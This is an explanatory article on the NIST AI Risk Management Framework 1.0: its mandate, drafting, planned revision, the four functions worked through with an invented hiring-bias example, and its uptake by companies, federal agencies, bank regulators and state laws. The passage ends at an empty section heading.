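# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0: origins, structure and reception

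## How Congress ordered the framework and NIST wrote it

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF, is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement science and technical standards. It is not a regulator and cannot fine a company for running a dangerous AI system. Congress told NIST to write the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a larger defence act.

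The document is 42 pages long. In the first half, NIST explains what makes AI risks hard to manage and names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The second half contains 72 short statements of good practice under four headings: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

### Risk, outcomes and the meaning of "voluntary"

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. NIST adapted this definition from ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management, and gives no formula for combining the two parts. An organisation therefore has to decide for itself how, for example, the risk from a chatbot that often gets a shop's opening hours wrong compares with the risk from a hospital model that very rarely misjudges a dying patient.

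ISO defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". In practice, people identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad it would be, and decide whether to reduce the risk, transfer it to someone else, avoid it by not building the system, or accept it. Residual risk is whatever remains after that. An organisation's risk tolerance is the amount of risk it is ready to bear to achieve its aims, and NIST deliberately sets no level for it.

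The 72 statements, which NIST calls subcategories, describe outcomes. Under GOVERN 1.6, for instance, an organisation has a mechanism for keeping an inventory of its AI systems, but NIST does not specify what the inventory should record or how often anyone should check it. Version 1.0 imposes no legal duties or penalties, and unlike a standard written for certification, it has no requirements precise enough for an outside auditor to certify that an organisation meets them. NIST states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist" and allows organisations to choose which subcategories to use.

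A company that worked through all 72 outcomes and a company that picked a dozen can both truthfully claim to use the AI RMF. The claim therefore means little until the company shows which outcomes it chose and what records it kept.

The framework is voluntary, but a bill drafted in March 2026, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*, would require federal agencies to use it. Its drafters evidently thought existing law imposed no such general requirement.

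### What Congress asked for

The mandate is in the U.S. Code at title 15, section 278h-1(c). Congress gave NIST's director two years from 1 January 2021 to "work to develop, and periodically update" a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI, together with public and private organisations that had to include the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. NIST published the framework 25 days after the two years ended. Whether it missed a deadline depends on how one reads "work to develop", which strictly requires work within the period but not a finished document.

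Congress also authorised $64 million for fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million for 2025. The authorisation did not itself provide the money, and it covered all the AI work in the same section of the law, including standards and guidance on datasets.

After the timetable comes a list of six things that the framework "shall" do.

| What Congress required | What NIST delivered |
|---|---|
| Identify and provide standards, guidelines, best practices, methodologies, procedures and processes for developing trustworthy AI, assessing it and mitigating its risks | Outcomes for all three tasks; suggested actions only in the Playbook, a separate online companion |
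| Establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, twelve of them listed by name | Definitions or descriptions for most of the twelve; none for ethics or for verification |
| Provide case studies of implementation | None in version 1.0; examples later on a website |
| Align with international standards, as appropriate | Many definitions from ISO and the OECD; crosswalks, meaning tables that match the framework with other standards |
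| Incorporate voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices | Consensus definitions and pointers to other guidance; little detail on industry practice |
| Not prescribe specific information or communications technology products or services | No such prescription |

Of Congress's requirements, NIST met the third, for case studies, least well. When it opened its online AI Resource Center on 30 March 2023, two months after the release, the site included a page of examples. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still directs readers there. Those examples can satisfy the requirement only if "the framework" includes its companion material as well as the document.

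Version 1.0 does not include a test for bias. Under MEASURE 2.11, the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. This lack of methods is more forgivable than the missing definition of verification, because NIST acknowledged in the same document that experts had reached no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk. The missing definition is odder because NIST uses the word throughout, in its phrase "test, evaluation, verification, and validation".

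### Eighteen months of drafting

NIST publicly began work on the framework on 29 July 2021, when it published a request for information in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's official journal, and gave people three weeks to reply. It asked what made AI risks hardest to manage, how organisations defined trustworthiness, and whether they handled AI risk together with risks such as cybersecurity and privacy. It also asked which existing standards and regulations it should take into account, and how developers could design AI inclusively and reduce harm to individuals and groups.

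Much of the framework's form was already fixed by then. Congress had decided that it would be voluntary. NIST said in the notice that it wanted a "catalog of outcomes" and no "one-size-fits-all requirements", that executives without AI training should be able to understand the framework, and that it should work under any country's law. Commenters could still shape the contents, but a request for binding thresholds conflicted with the decision to make the framework voluntary. NIST traced the project to the Act, the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and a 2019 federal plan for AI standards.

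NIST (2021) recorded the rest of the process in a running timeline. Staff summarised the responses before a first workshop on 19–21 October 2021, and NIST released a concept paper for comment on 13 December. NIST announced the first full draft on 17 March 2022 and the second on 18 August. A workshop followed each draft, on 29–31 March and 18–19 October, and NIST published the final text in January 2023. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page at the AI Resource Center, more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed over the 18 months. NIST's catalogue lists Elham Tabassi (2023) as the only author.

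In its July 2021 notice, NIST listed "characteristics" such as accuracy, reliability, privacy and safety separately from the "principles" of transparency, fairness and accountability. In the final 2023 text, it merged the two lists into a single set of seven characteristics and folded accuracy and robustness into the first, "valid and reliable". Under the framework, fairness is therefore something an organisation evaluates and documents, just as it does security.

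Version 1.0 also gives more attention to benefits than the 2021 notice did. The notice described managing as identifying, assessing, responding to and communicating risks. In version 1.0, NIST asks organisations to look for positive impacts as well, and one category of the Manage function covers strategies to "maximize AI benefits and minimize negative impacts".

The list of qualities that NIST wanted the framework to have grew from eight to ten. NIST wrote in 2023 that these attributes had "remained intact", which is roughly right, though the first line now included "resource-efficient" and "pro-innovation". The 2021 notice had already mentioned cost-effectiveness and fostering innovation. In version 1.0, NIST doesn't credit any of these changes to a particular commenter.

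NIST modelled this work on its Cybersecurity Framework, a guide first aimed at operators of critical infrastructure. In its 2021 Federal Register notice, NIST promised to follow the open and collaborative process it had used to develop that guide and a later one on privacy. The layout is similar too. In an appendix to version 1.0, NIST writes that its frameworks describe outcomes without prescribing methods, and often have a "Core" that divides into functions, then categories, then subcategories.

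In the same appendix, NIST lists problems that earlier guidance could not adequately handle, including harmful bias, generative AI, the adaptation of models trained in one domain for use in another, and attacks specific to machine learning, such as extracting a copy of a model. NIST did not fill the gap on generative AI until July 2024, a year and a half after the framework, when it published a separate profile on the subject.

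### The order to revise version 1.0

NIST calls the framework a living document and numbers its versions to distinguish minor revisions from major ones, so a small update would be 1.1 and an overhaul 2.0. It promised to log every change in a version table and to hold a review with formal outside input no later than 2028.

The Trump administration sought changes ahead of that schedule. In a January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump gave advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House released the plan on 23 July 2025. According to NIST's summary of its instructions, the agency must revise the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

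Two of those three subjects, "misinformation" and "climate change", are not mentioned by name in version 1.0. The closest passages to climate change concern the energy use and environmental impact of computing. The main one is MEASURE 2.12, under which an organisation assesses the environmental impact of training and managing its models. It is unclear whether NIST will treat such passages as references to climate change.

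The framework refers to diversity in several places. The heading of GOVERN 3 gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", and GOVERN 3.1 calls for diverse teams to inform decisions about risk. MAP 1.2 mentions demographic diversity, and similar language appears in the section on the framework's audience and in two appendices. GOVERN 3.2, however, covers roles in the human oversight of AI systems, not the make-up of the workforce. If NIST deletes GOVERN 3, it will have to move GOVERN 3.2 elsewhere, and organisations that have keyed their records to the old numbers will have to update them.

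The administration's reasons were broad. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted the January 2025 order as calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". On that view, advice about the demographics of a risk team puts a social agenda in a technical document. In favor of keeping the language, NIST argues in version 1.0 that diverse teams share their assumptions more openly and so notice problems that others miss, though it cites no study for this.

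The disagreement is over whether demographic variety catches risks that a mix of professions and outside consultation would miss. Other parts of the framework already provide for both. Under MEASURE 1.3, for example, organisations consult affected communities where their own risk tolerance makes it necessary. Removing GOVERN 3.1 would therefore weaken the framework's coverage of overlooked groups but not end it. The law also limits the revision, because an action plan cannot repeal the statute in which Congress listed fairness and bias among the terms the framework must define.

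Version 1.0 was still the current text on NIST's pages in August 2026. NIST described a revised version as "in progress" but had listed no version 1.1 or 2.0. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a blog post from March, acknowledges that no single document of that name has been released. A supplier who advertises compliance with "AI RMF 1.1" should have to show where NIST published it. Under the numbering rule, deleting a few references looks like a minor revision, which would make the next version 1.1, but a wider rewrite could justify 2.0.

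### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the White House objected that the old name implied tools that merely copy human thinking. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress.

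*Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (Wiley Rein, 2026) explains that the order gives "super intelligence" (SI) the existing statutory definition of AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. This definition includes spam filters. AI safety researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people, which is not what the term would mean in a new NIST document.

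Documents agencies had already issued keep their wording, so the AI RMF keeps its name. By 30 September NIST had retitled its general topic page *Super intelligence*, but the link on it still read "AI Risk Management Framework". Newer publications use "SI". In early November NIST published a report from its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), held in May, and a week later NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems", with comments open until 18 December. Anyone searching for NIST's current guidance now needs to use both "AI" and "SI".

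A revised framework would presumably adopt SI too, since it would be a new document. That could cause problems under the mandate, in which Congress still uses the term "artificial intelligence systems" and asks NIST to align with international standards that use the same term. Wiley Rein's lawyers expect similar problems for companies if federal terms diverge from those in state laws, industry standards and the companies' own compliance programmes.

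## How an organisation applies the four functions

To judge an AI system, an organisation needs some idea of what a good one is like. NIST describes a trustworthy system by seven characteristics:

- valid and reliable: evidence shows that the system does its intended job, and it goes on doing it under the expected conditions
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it resists attacks, and it keeps working or recovers when something unexpected happens
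- accountable and transparent: people can find out what the system did, and someone answers for it
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means
- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over their information
- fair, with harmful bias managed: the organisation has looked for discrimination and other harmful bias, and has dealt with what it found

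Validity is the base for the other six trustworthiness characteristics. A hiring model that picked applicants at random would treat men and women almost alike, but no employer should use it, because it would not identify suitable applicants.

The characteristics can also conflict. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret, and techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when data are scarce. NIST leaves these trade-offs to the organisation, asking only that it make them openly and justify them. The organisation can measure how large a trade-off is, but the choice depends on values. NIST also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is hard to reconcile with advice to give up some of one characteristic for more of another. An outsider can at least check whether the organisation recorded what it gave up and why.

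### Nineteen categories and a usual order

The four functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Govern has 6 categories and 19 subcategories, Map has 5 and 18, Measure has 4 and 22, and Manage has 4 and 13. In *AI RMF Core* (2023), NIST expects most users to begin with Govern, go on to Map, and then turn to Measure or Manage. They should return to earlier steps as they learn more.

Alder and Birch are two invented firms that buy the same AI model to screen job applications. Each receives 5,000 applications from men and 5,000 from women. At both firms, the model will pass 30% of the men and 21% of the women on to a recruiter, though neither firm knows this yet.

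### Govern

Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other functions can apply to a single system. After carrying out Govern, the organisation should have written policies, an inventory of its AI systems, trained staff, named people accountable for each system, and a procedure for retiring a system safely.

Under GOVERN 1.3, the organisation sets up a way to decide how much risk management each system needs, given the organisation's risk tolerance. A model that predicts when printers will run out of toner needs very little, but a hiring model needs much more because NIST suggests giving higher initial priority to systems that use personal data or affect people. Under GOVERN 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Because both firms bought their model, they also need GOVERN 6, which covers suppliers and what to do when a supplier's system fails. GOVERN 3.1,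 on diverse teams, may be removed in the planned revision.

The main choice under Govern is who can stop a system. Govern fails when the policy names a responsible person who cannot stop the system or has good reason not to. Suppose that only Birch's head of recruitment, whose bonus depends on filling jobs quickly, can suspend the model. Birch could have excellent policies and still never suspend it. NIST concedes that using the framework will not by itself create the right incentives, and that senior managers have to commit to it.

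### Map

In Map, the organisation works out what the system is for, where it will run, who will use it and whom it could affect. It should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system.

Under MAP 1.5, the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances. Alder requires the women's pass rate to be at least 0.80 times the men's, while Birch sets its minimum at 0.65. NIST tells organisations to follow existing laws and sector guidelines first and, where there are none, to "define reasonable risk tolerance", but it does not define "reasonable". Apart from a passage on halting systems whose risks are unacceptable, NIST sets no limit on risk that would rule out Birch's figure.

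Under MAP 5.1, the firms estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, good or bad. They can draw on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team. For a wrongly rejected applicant, the harm might be one lost interview or several more months without work. A firm could enter the estimates as "medium" and "high" in a spreadsheet, but the entry is much more useful if the firm also records where they came from.

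The Map function also covers human oversight, under MAP 3.5. If recruiters see only the applicants whom the model passes, no person reviews the 3,500 men and 3,950 women it rejects. The organisation could keep a promise of "human review of all hires" and still leave these applicants without any human review.

Both firms decide to go ahead with testing the model on the applications before using it for real decisions. The go/no-go decision is easy to fake. A firm that has already signed a three-year contract with the supplier may hold the meeting but is unlikely to choose "no". A firm can also fail by leaving the tolerance blank until the test results arrive and then choosing a number that the system meets.

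### Measure

Measure has 22 subcategories, the most of the four functions. Thirteen of them are in MEASURE 2, where the organisation evaluates the system against the trustworthiness characteristics. By the end of Measure, the organisation should have test results, test methods that other people could repeat, and a record of what it did not test.

That last record comes from MEASURE 1.1. The organisation starts with its most significant risks and documents any risk or characteristic that it will not or cannot measure. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook's chapter on this function, suggests adding a justification for each omission. Alder, for instance, has no data on applicants' disabilities, so it can't calculate a pass rate for disabled people. If Alder leaves this gap out of the report, a reader may assume that it tested for disability bias and found none.

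MEASURE 1.3 calls for assessment by outside assessors, the organisation's own experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. Birch could therefore meet it with an analyst who reports to the head of recruitment. In the Playbook, NIST suggests checking whether assessors have enough independence and resources, which is a better test than their job titles.

The firms now run the model, which passes 1,500 men and 1,050 women, a ratio of 0.70. The gap of nine percentage points is about ten times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

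MEASURE 2.11, on fairness, requires an organisation only to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. An organisation that finds a great deal of bias can therefore still achieve this outcome by documenting it. MEASURE 2.6, on safety, is stricter because it requires the organisation to show that the remaining risk does not exceed its tolerance.

Measurement can also fail because the test was too simple or too unlike real use. An average can hide poor performance for one group, and a model that did well on last year's applicants may do worse on this year's. MEASURE 2.4 therefore covers monitoring after launch, and under MEASURE 3.3 the organisation gives affected people a way to report problems and appeal outcomes.

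### What the Playbook adds to MEASURE 2.11

Each Playbook entry has background, suggested actions, questions to document and references. For MEASURE 2.11, NIST expands one sentence into a fairness assessment that a team could carry out. The team identifies the kinds of harm, such as denying people an opportunity or stereotyping them, and the groups at risk, including overlapping ones such as older women. It then quantifies the harm, looks for differences that matter in context, and investigates their causes. NIST also suggests checking for proxies, which are inputs such as a postcode that can indirectly reveal a person's group.

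The team has to choose a metric, and the choice can decide the result. NIST's list includes demographic parity, which compares pass rates, and equal opportunity, which compares pass rates among qualified people only. By demographic parity, the two firms have a ratio of 0.70. But suppose that 2,000 of the men and 1,400 of the women were qualified, and that everyone who passed was qualified. The model then passed 75% of the qualified men and 75% of the qualified women, so there is no gap by equal opportunity. That result depends on how the firm defines "qualified". If the definition comes from the ratings of managers who undervalued women, the metric will miss the bias that remains.

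Most importantly for the example, NIST also advises organisations to define acceptable levels of difference and to decide in advance what they will do if a disparity exceeds them. It gives no numbers for these levels. The Playbook, like the framework, is voluntary, so a firm can achieve the outcome in MEASURE 2.11 without following any of its suggestions.

### Whether the law sets the limit

Under GOVERN 1.1, an organisation understands, manages and documents its legal requirements. If neither firm may accept a ratio of 0.70, the prohibition has to come from those requirements or from the firm's own policy.

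In the United States, the obvious candidate is the four-fifths rule, which four federal agencies adopted in guidelines in 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally treat a pass rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. It is a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.80 does not settle whether an employer broke the law. In its guide to bias in AI, NIST (2022) notes that federal appeals courts disagree on whether plaintiffs must show that a gap is large in practice as well as statistically significant. The distinction matters at Alder's limit. If the women's rate rose to 25%, the ratio would be 0.83, which satisfies the rule, but the remaining gap would still be more than five times its standard error.

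The rule may also be withdrawn. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), published by the Justice Department in June, calls the guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. The guidelines were still in effect at the time. The federal government's personnel office then removed them from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The National Law Review reported that month that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, planned to rescind its part of the guidelines in November, with effect from January 2027. The proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To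 Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal the statute. As the Office of Legal Counsel describes the test, a plaintiff first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparity. Birch's records could become evidence in such a case, especially if they show that Birch knew of an alternative and rejected it.

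Alder could face a different legal risk if it follows the Playbook's advice to set an acceptable disparity and act when results exceed it. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if an employer makes it to alter the racial balance, and it cites a court that applied similar reasoning to sex. Giving women a lower pass mark would be the riskiest way to follow the advice.

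### Manage

In Manage, the organisation decides what to do about the risks it has found. By the end, it should have decided whether to proceed, chosen a response to each serious risk, and planned how to monitor the system and switch it off.

Under MANAGE 1.1, the organisation decides a second time whether to proceed, now using test results. Under MANAGE 1.3, it chooses whether to mitigate, avoid, transfer or accept each high-priority risk. A contract that makes the supplier pay for lawsuits would transfer the firm's financial risk but would not help a rejected applicant.

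Alder must act under its own limit. Its analysts find that the model marks people down for career breaks, and that these breaks do not predict job performance. The supplier removes the penalty for everyone. In a new test the women's rate rises to 25%, which means 200 more women, while the men's stays at 30%. The ratio is now 0.83 and Alder proceeds. Alder can also justify the change on grounds of validity, which should help if anyone challenges its motive.

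Birch's ratio of 0.70 is above its minimum of 0.65, so it records the ratio, accepts the risk and proceeds with the original model. Both firms have followed the framework.

Each still has residual risk to document under MANAGE 1.4, but NIST defines the term inconsistently. Earlier in the framework it means whatever risk remains after treatment, while in MANAGE 1.4 it means "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Alder has mitigated its gap without closing it, so the remaining five points clearly count under the earlier definition, though Alder might argue that they don't under MANAGE 1.4. The Playbook chapter, NIST's *Manage*, points towards disclosure because it includes risks with only "minimal mitigation", but Alder could say that its own mitigation was more than minimal. It is safer to report the five points.

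MANAGE 1.4 is also narrow in scope, because the documentation covers only risks to organisations that acquire the system and to its end users. In a hiring system, the end users are recruiters. NIST classes applicants separately, as "affected individuals", so a firm could satisfy the wording without considering them. MANAGE 4.3 includes applicants, because it covers telling affected communities about incidents and errors.

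MANAGE 2.4 covers switching a system off when its performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. NIST suggests setting thresholds for this in advance, keeping a backup process, and preserving material for later investigation. Alder might decide that recruiters will take over if the ratio falls below 0.80 in any month. Such a plan usually fails because the organisation no longer has recruiters who could take over. A vague statement of purpose also makes it hard to tell when to switch a system off. If Birch wrote in Map that the model's purpose was "to shorten the applicant list", almost any result would be consistent with its intended use.

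### Profiles and the work plan

A profile is the framework applied to a particular setting. A use-case profile covers one application, and NIST gives hiring as an example. A cross-sectoral profile, such as the Generative AI Profile, covers a technology or activity that many sectors share, such as large language models. A temporal profile describes how an organisation manages AI risk now (a Current Profile) or how it wants to (a Target Profile). NIST does not prescribe a profile template.

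Comparing a Current Profile with a Target Profile shows what work remains. Alder's comparison might look like this:

| Outcome | Current Profile | Target Profile | Work to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 1.3 | The team that runs the model also tests it | An analyst from another department tests it | Appoint the analyst and give them access to the data |
| MEASURE 2.11 | One test before launch, by sex only | Monthly tests by sex, age and both together | Collect ages lawfully and build the test |
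| MANAGE 2.4 | Recruiters cannot work without the model | Recruiters can take over within two days | Write a procedure and rehearse it |

Alder then adds an owner, a deadline and a budget to each row, and starts with the gaps that matter most for its risks. The weak point is that the organisation writes its own target. Birch could copy its current practice into the target column, find no gaps and report that it had reached its Target Profile.

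### Documents to ask for

Someone judging an organisation's claim to have applied the framework should ask for the records behind it. NIST does not require this set of records, but an organisation that did the work should be able to produce most of them.

| Document | What to check |
|---|---|
| List of the subcategories used and left out | Whether the organisation gives reasons for leaving out important ones |
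| Inventory entry and statement of purpose (GOVERN 1.6, MAP 1.1) | Whether they describe the version now in use |
| Risk tolerance (MAP 1.5) | Who approved it, and whether its date is earlier than the test results |
| Impact assessment and first go/no-go decision (MAP 5.1) | Where the estimates came from, and whether "no" was a real option |
| Test report (MEASURE 1.1, 1.3 and 2.11) | Who ran the tests, which metrics they rejected, and what they did not measure |
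| Decision to proceed and risk responses (MANAGE 1.1 and 1.3) | Whether an executive with the power to refuse signed it |
| Statement of residual risk (MANAGE 1.4) | Who received it, and whether it includes risks that the organisation only partly reduced |
| Monitoring log and shutdown procedure (MANAGE 2.4 and 4.1) | Whether anyone has rehearsed the shutdown |

If time is short, following one risk through all of these is better than skimming every file. In the hiring example, the reader would look for the pass-rate gap in the impact assessment, find the limit the firm set for it, and compare that limit with the test result. The decision to proceed should mention the same gap, and the monitoring log should have recent figures for it. If the trail stops at the test report, the firm measured the gap but there is no evidence that it acted on it.

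## Who uses the framework and what their use shows

Nobody has to tell NIST that they use the AI RMF, so there is no official count of users. The word "adoption" also covers four different activities:

- citing: an organisation endorses the framework or mentions it in a policy
- mapping: it matches the practices it already has to the subcategories
- carrying out: it does the work the subcategories describe, and changes its practice where it falls short
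- outside checking: someone independent examines the work and the records

Citing the framework takes little effort. NIST keeps a page of supportive statements from companies and other organisations, introduced with the claim that the framework's success "depends upon its widespread use". Wide use may be necessary for the framework to do much good, but counting endorsements would treat Alder and Birch, the two firms with very different limits on bias, as equal successes.

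### Workday, Microsoft and San José

Workday, which sells software for human resources and finance, wrote one of the fuller company accounts of using the framework. According to *Using the AI Risk Management Framework*, Workday's privacy and data engineers first matched the company's existing controls to the framework's categories and subcategories, and noted what they could refine. Staff from several departments then wrote new guidelines for responsible AI and changed how the company rates a product's risk. Workday also wrote a questionnaire about AI tools it buys, set up an advisory board that includes its chief legal, technology and compliance officers, and clarified separate reporting lines for AI developers and the teams that govern their work.

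Workday reports doing much more than citing the framework. Its separate reporting lines, for instance, address the problem at Birch, where the only person who could stop the model had a reason not to. But Workday does not list the gaps it found, give a test result or name a product that it changed or withheld. Its account is decent evidence of mapping and of some work under Govern, but weak evidence of anything under Measure or Manage. Workday also took part in every stage of the framework's development, so it was not a neutral tester.

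NIST published the account, but states on its *Use Cases* page that it does not validate or endorse any organisation's approach. The page invites organisations to submit their own examples.

Microsoft's 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* uses the framework's four functions to describe how the company builds generative AI applications. This helps readers compare Microsoft's practices with the framework, but a company can sort its practices under four headings without changing any of them.

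The City of San José (2023), in California, was more candid and published the gaps it found when it compared its practices with the framework. The city already had central oversight, risk assessments and a public register of its algorithms, but it found weaknesses in formal policy, staff education, user feedback and system evaluation. Staff scored every subcategory, and the averages were 2.8 for Map, 2.3 for both Govern and Manage, and 1.7 for Measure.

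The city attributed its low Measure score partly to buying most of its AI systems, since many Measure subcategories concern the technical development of models. This only partly excuses the score, because a buyer can still test a product on its own data before relying on it, as Alder and Birch did. The averages are also of limited use to an outsider, because an average of 1.7 across 22 subcategories could hide a much lower score for fairness or safety.

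San José now has a citywide AI policy, which was one of the next steps it had proposed. The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* defines staff roles and sets up processes for assessing risks. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan* (2024), which staff based on the AI RMF and on NIST's guide to computer security incidents, guides a response team through preparation, detection, containment and recovery. These documents fill some of the gaps the city found when it assessed itself, but a log of incidents handled under the plan, or a test that led the city to reject a product, would be stronger evidence that it carries out the framework in daily work.

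Other public bodies have only described what they already do. At a workshop on putting the framework into practice, Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) invited organisations such as Allegheny County's Department of Human Services to present their uses of AI and discuss with researchers what support they needed. The presentations could help a county find gaps in its practices, but taking part does not show that it filled them.

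### From voluntary guide to agency duty

Federal agencies came closest to having to follow the framework under President Biden. In Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, he instructed the White House budget office to set minimum practices, based partly on the AI RMF, for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. The practices included consulting the public, checking data quality, reducing discrimination and monitoring systems in use. Biden also told the Department of Homeland Security to work the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure.

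The budget office issued its memo, M-24-10, in March 2024. It gave agencies until December to follow the minimum practices or stop using noncompliant systems, unless they obtained an extension or waiver. The voluntary framework had thus become a source of requirements for agencies, although they did not have to work through all 72 subcategories.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In April, the budget office replaced the memo with M-25-21, which kept much of the mechanism. For "high-impact" AI, agencies had to test before deployment, assess the likely impact and monitor the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds the new memo's broad aims also "reflected in" the AI RMF. Because the two documents are similar, an agency that follows the memo will do much of what NIST describes under Map, Measure and Manage, but its duty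 to do so comes from the budget office.

In late 2022, before NIST published version 1.0, Congress passed a law requiring every federal agency except the Department of Defense to keep an inventory of its current and planned AI uses. This requirement is close to the framework's GOVERN 1.6 outcome, but it does not depend on the framework.

Some members of Congress want to go much further. Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act in November 2023, and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a House version, H.R. 6936, in January 2024. Neither became law before that Congress ended. Lieu's 2026 version, H.R. 8819, will also lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

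The 2026 bill's stated purpose is to require agencies to use the AI RMF, but the text introduced in the U.S. Congress does not directly order them to. Instead, NIST would write standards that set minimum requirements and are consistent with the framework where appropriate. It would send the standards that were ready to the Secretary of Commerce, who could make them binding. National security systems would be exempt. NIST would have to design the standards, as far as practicable, so that someone could assess whether an agency conformed to them, which means an agency could fail, as it cannot under version 1.0. NIST would also have to check periodically whether the standards worked.

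Any single AI bill is unlikely to become law. The Congressional Research Service counted hundreds of bills since 2017 that used the term "artificial intelligence", but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defence acts. The framework's original mandate also passed in a defence act, so Lieu's bill may have a better chance as part of one.

### Banks and their examiners

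On 19 February 2026 the Treasury Department released a version of the framework for financial services, which more than 100 financial institutions helped to develop. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes the Treasury partnership responsible for this version as describing it as "structurally aligned with the NIST AI RMF". According to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, the Treasury version turns NIST's generic guidance into 230 control objectives and includes a questionnaire that places a bank at a stage of AI adoption. A bank that has barely started adopting AI can skip the controls meant for later stages.

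The added detail makes the controls easier for outsiders to check than a sentence about evaluating fairness and documenting the results. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* explains that many of the controls specify system behaviour, assign an owner and call for evidence that should withstand an audit.

Banks have no legal duty to use the Treasury version. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) calls it "soft law" and predicts that it will become a reference in examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations, even where no regulator formally incorporates it. This is plausible, since examiners and customers need some list of questions to ask and this one is free, but it is a forecast lawyers made two weeks after publication.

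The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its own framework for examiners on 4 November 2026. Neither the executive summary nor the titles of the sixteen components mention the AI RMF. The OCC describes the document as a supplement to banks' existing practices in areas such as model risk, governance and compliance. Under the framework, examiners should not treat "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI, as a separate category of risk.

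The OCC framework still overlaps with NIST's. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, keep an inventory, and test its arrangements for suspending a system. These correspond roughly to MAP 1.1, GOVERN 1.6 and MANAGE 2.4. But bank regulators issued guidance on the risks of models in 2011, twelve years before version 1.0, so the overlap is poor evidence that the OCC borrowed from NIST. Morrison Foerster also notes that the examiner framework creates no enforceable requirements. A bank that cites the AI RMF to an OCC examiner may well have useful records to show, but it should not expect the citation to satisfy the examiner.

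### Legal defences in Colorado and Texas

State legislators gave the framework a more definite legal role. Colorado's AI act, as enacted in May 2024, required businesses that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to have a reasonable risk management programme. The AI RMF was one of the texts for judging whether a programme was reasonable. The act also gave a business a defence against the state attorney general if it found and fixed a violation, for example through its own testing, and otherwise complied with recognised guidance. Legislators named the latest version of the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

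A state task force recommended clarifying the act, and in 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, so anyone hoping to use that defence will need to check the current text first.

Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk framework. The AI RMF itself presumably counts as such a framework. A firm like Birch has less need of this defence because the Act bans only intentional discrimination, and a gap in pass rates is not enough on its own to prove intent.

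NIST never defined compliance with the framework, which created the same difficulty for both legislatures. A court asked whether Birch "complied" would have to decide, with little help from NIST, how many subcategories are enough and whether a minimum ratio of 0.65 was a reasonable tolerance or a way of avoiding the problem. Because the laws refer to the latest version, a federal revision could also change what counts as compliance in Colorado or Texas without a state vote.

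### How to read a crosswalk

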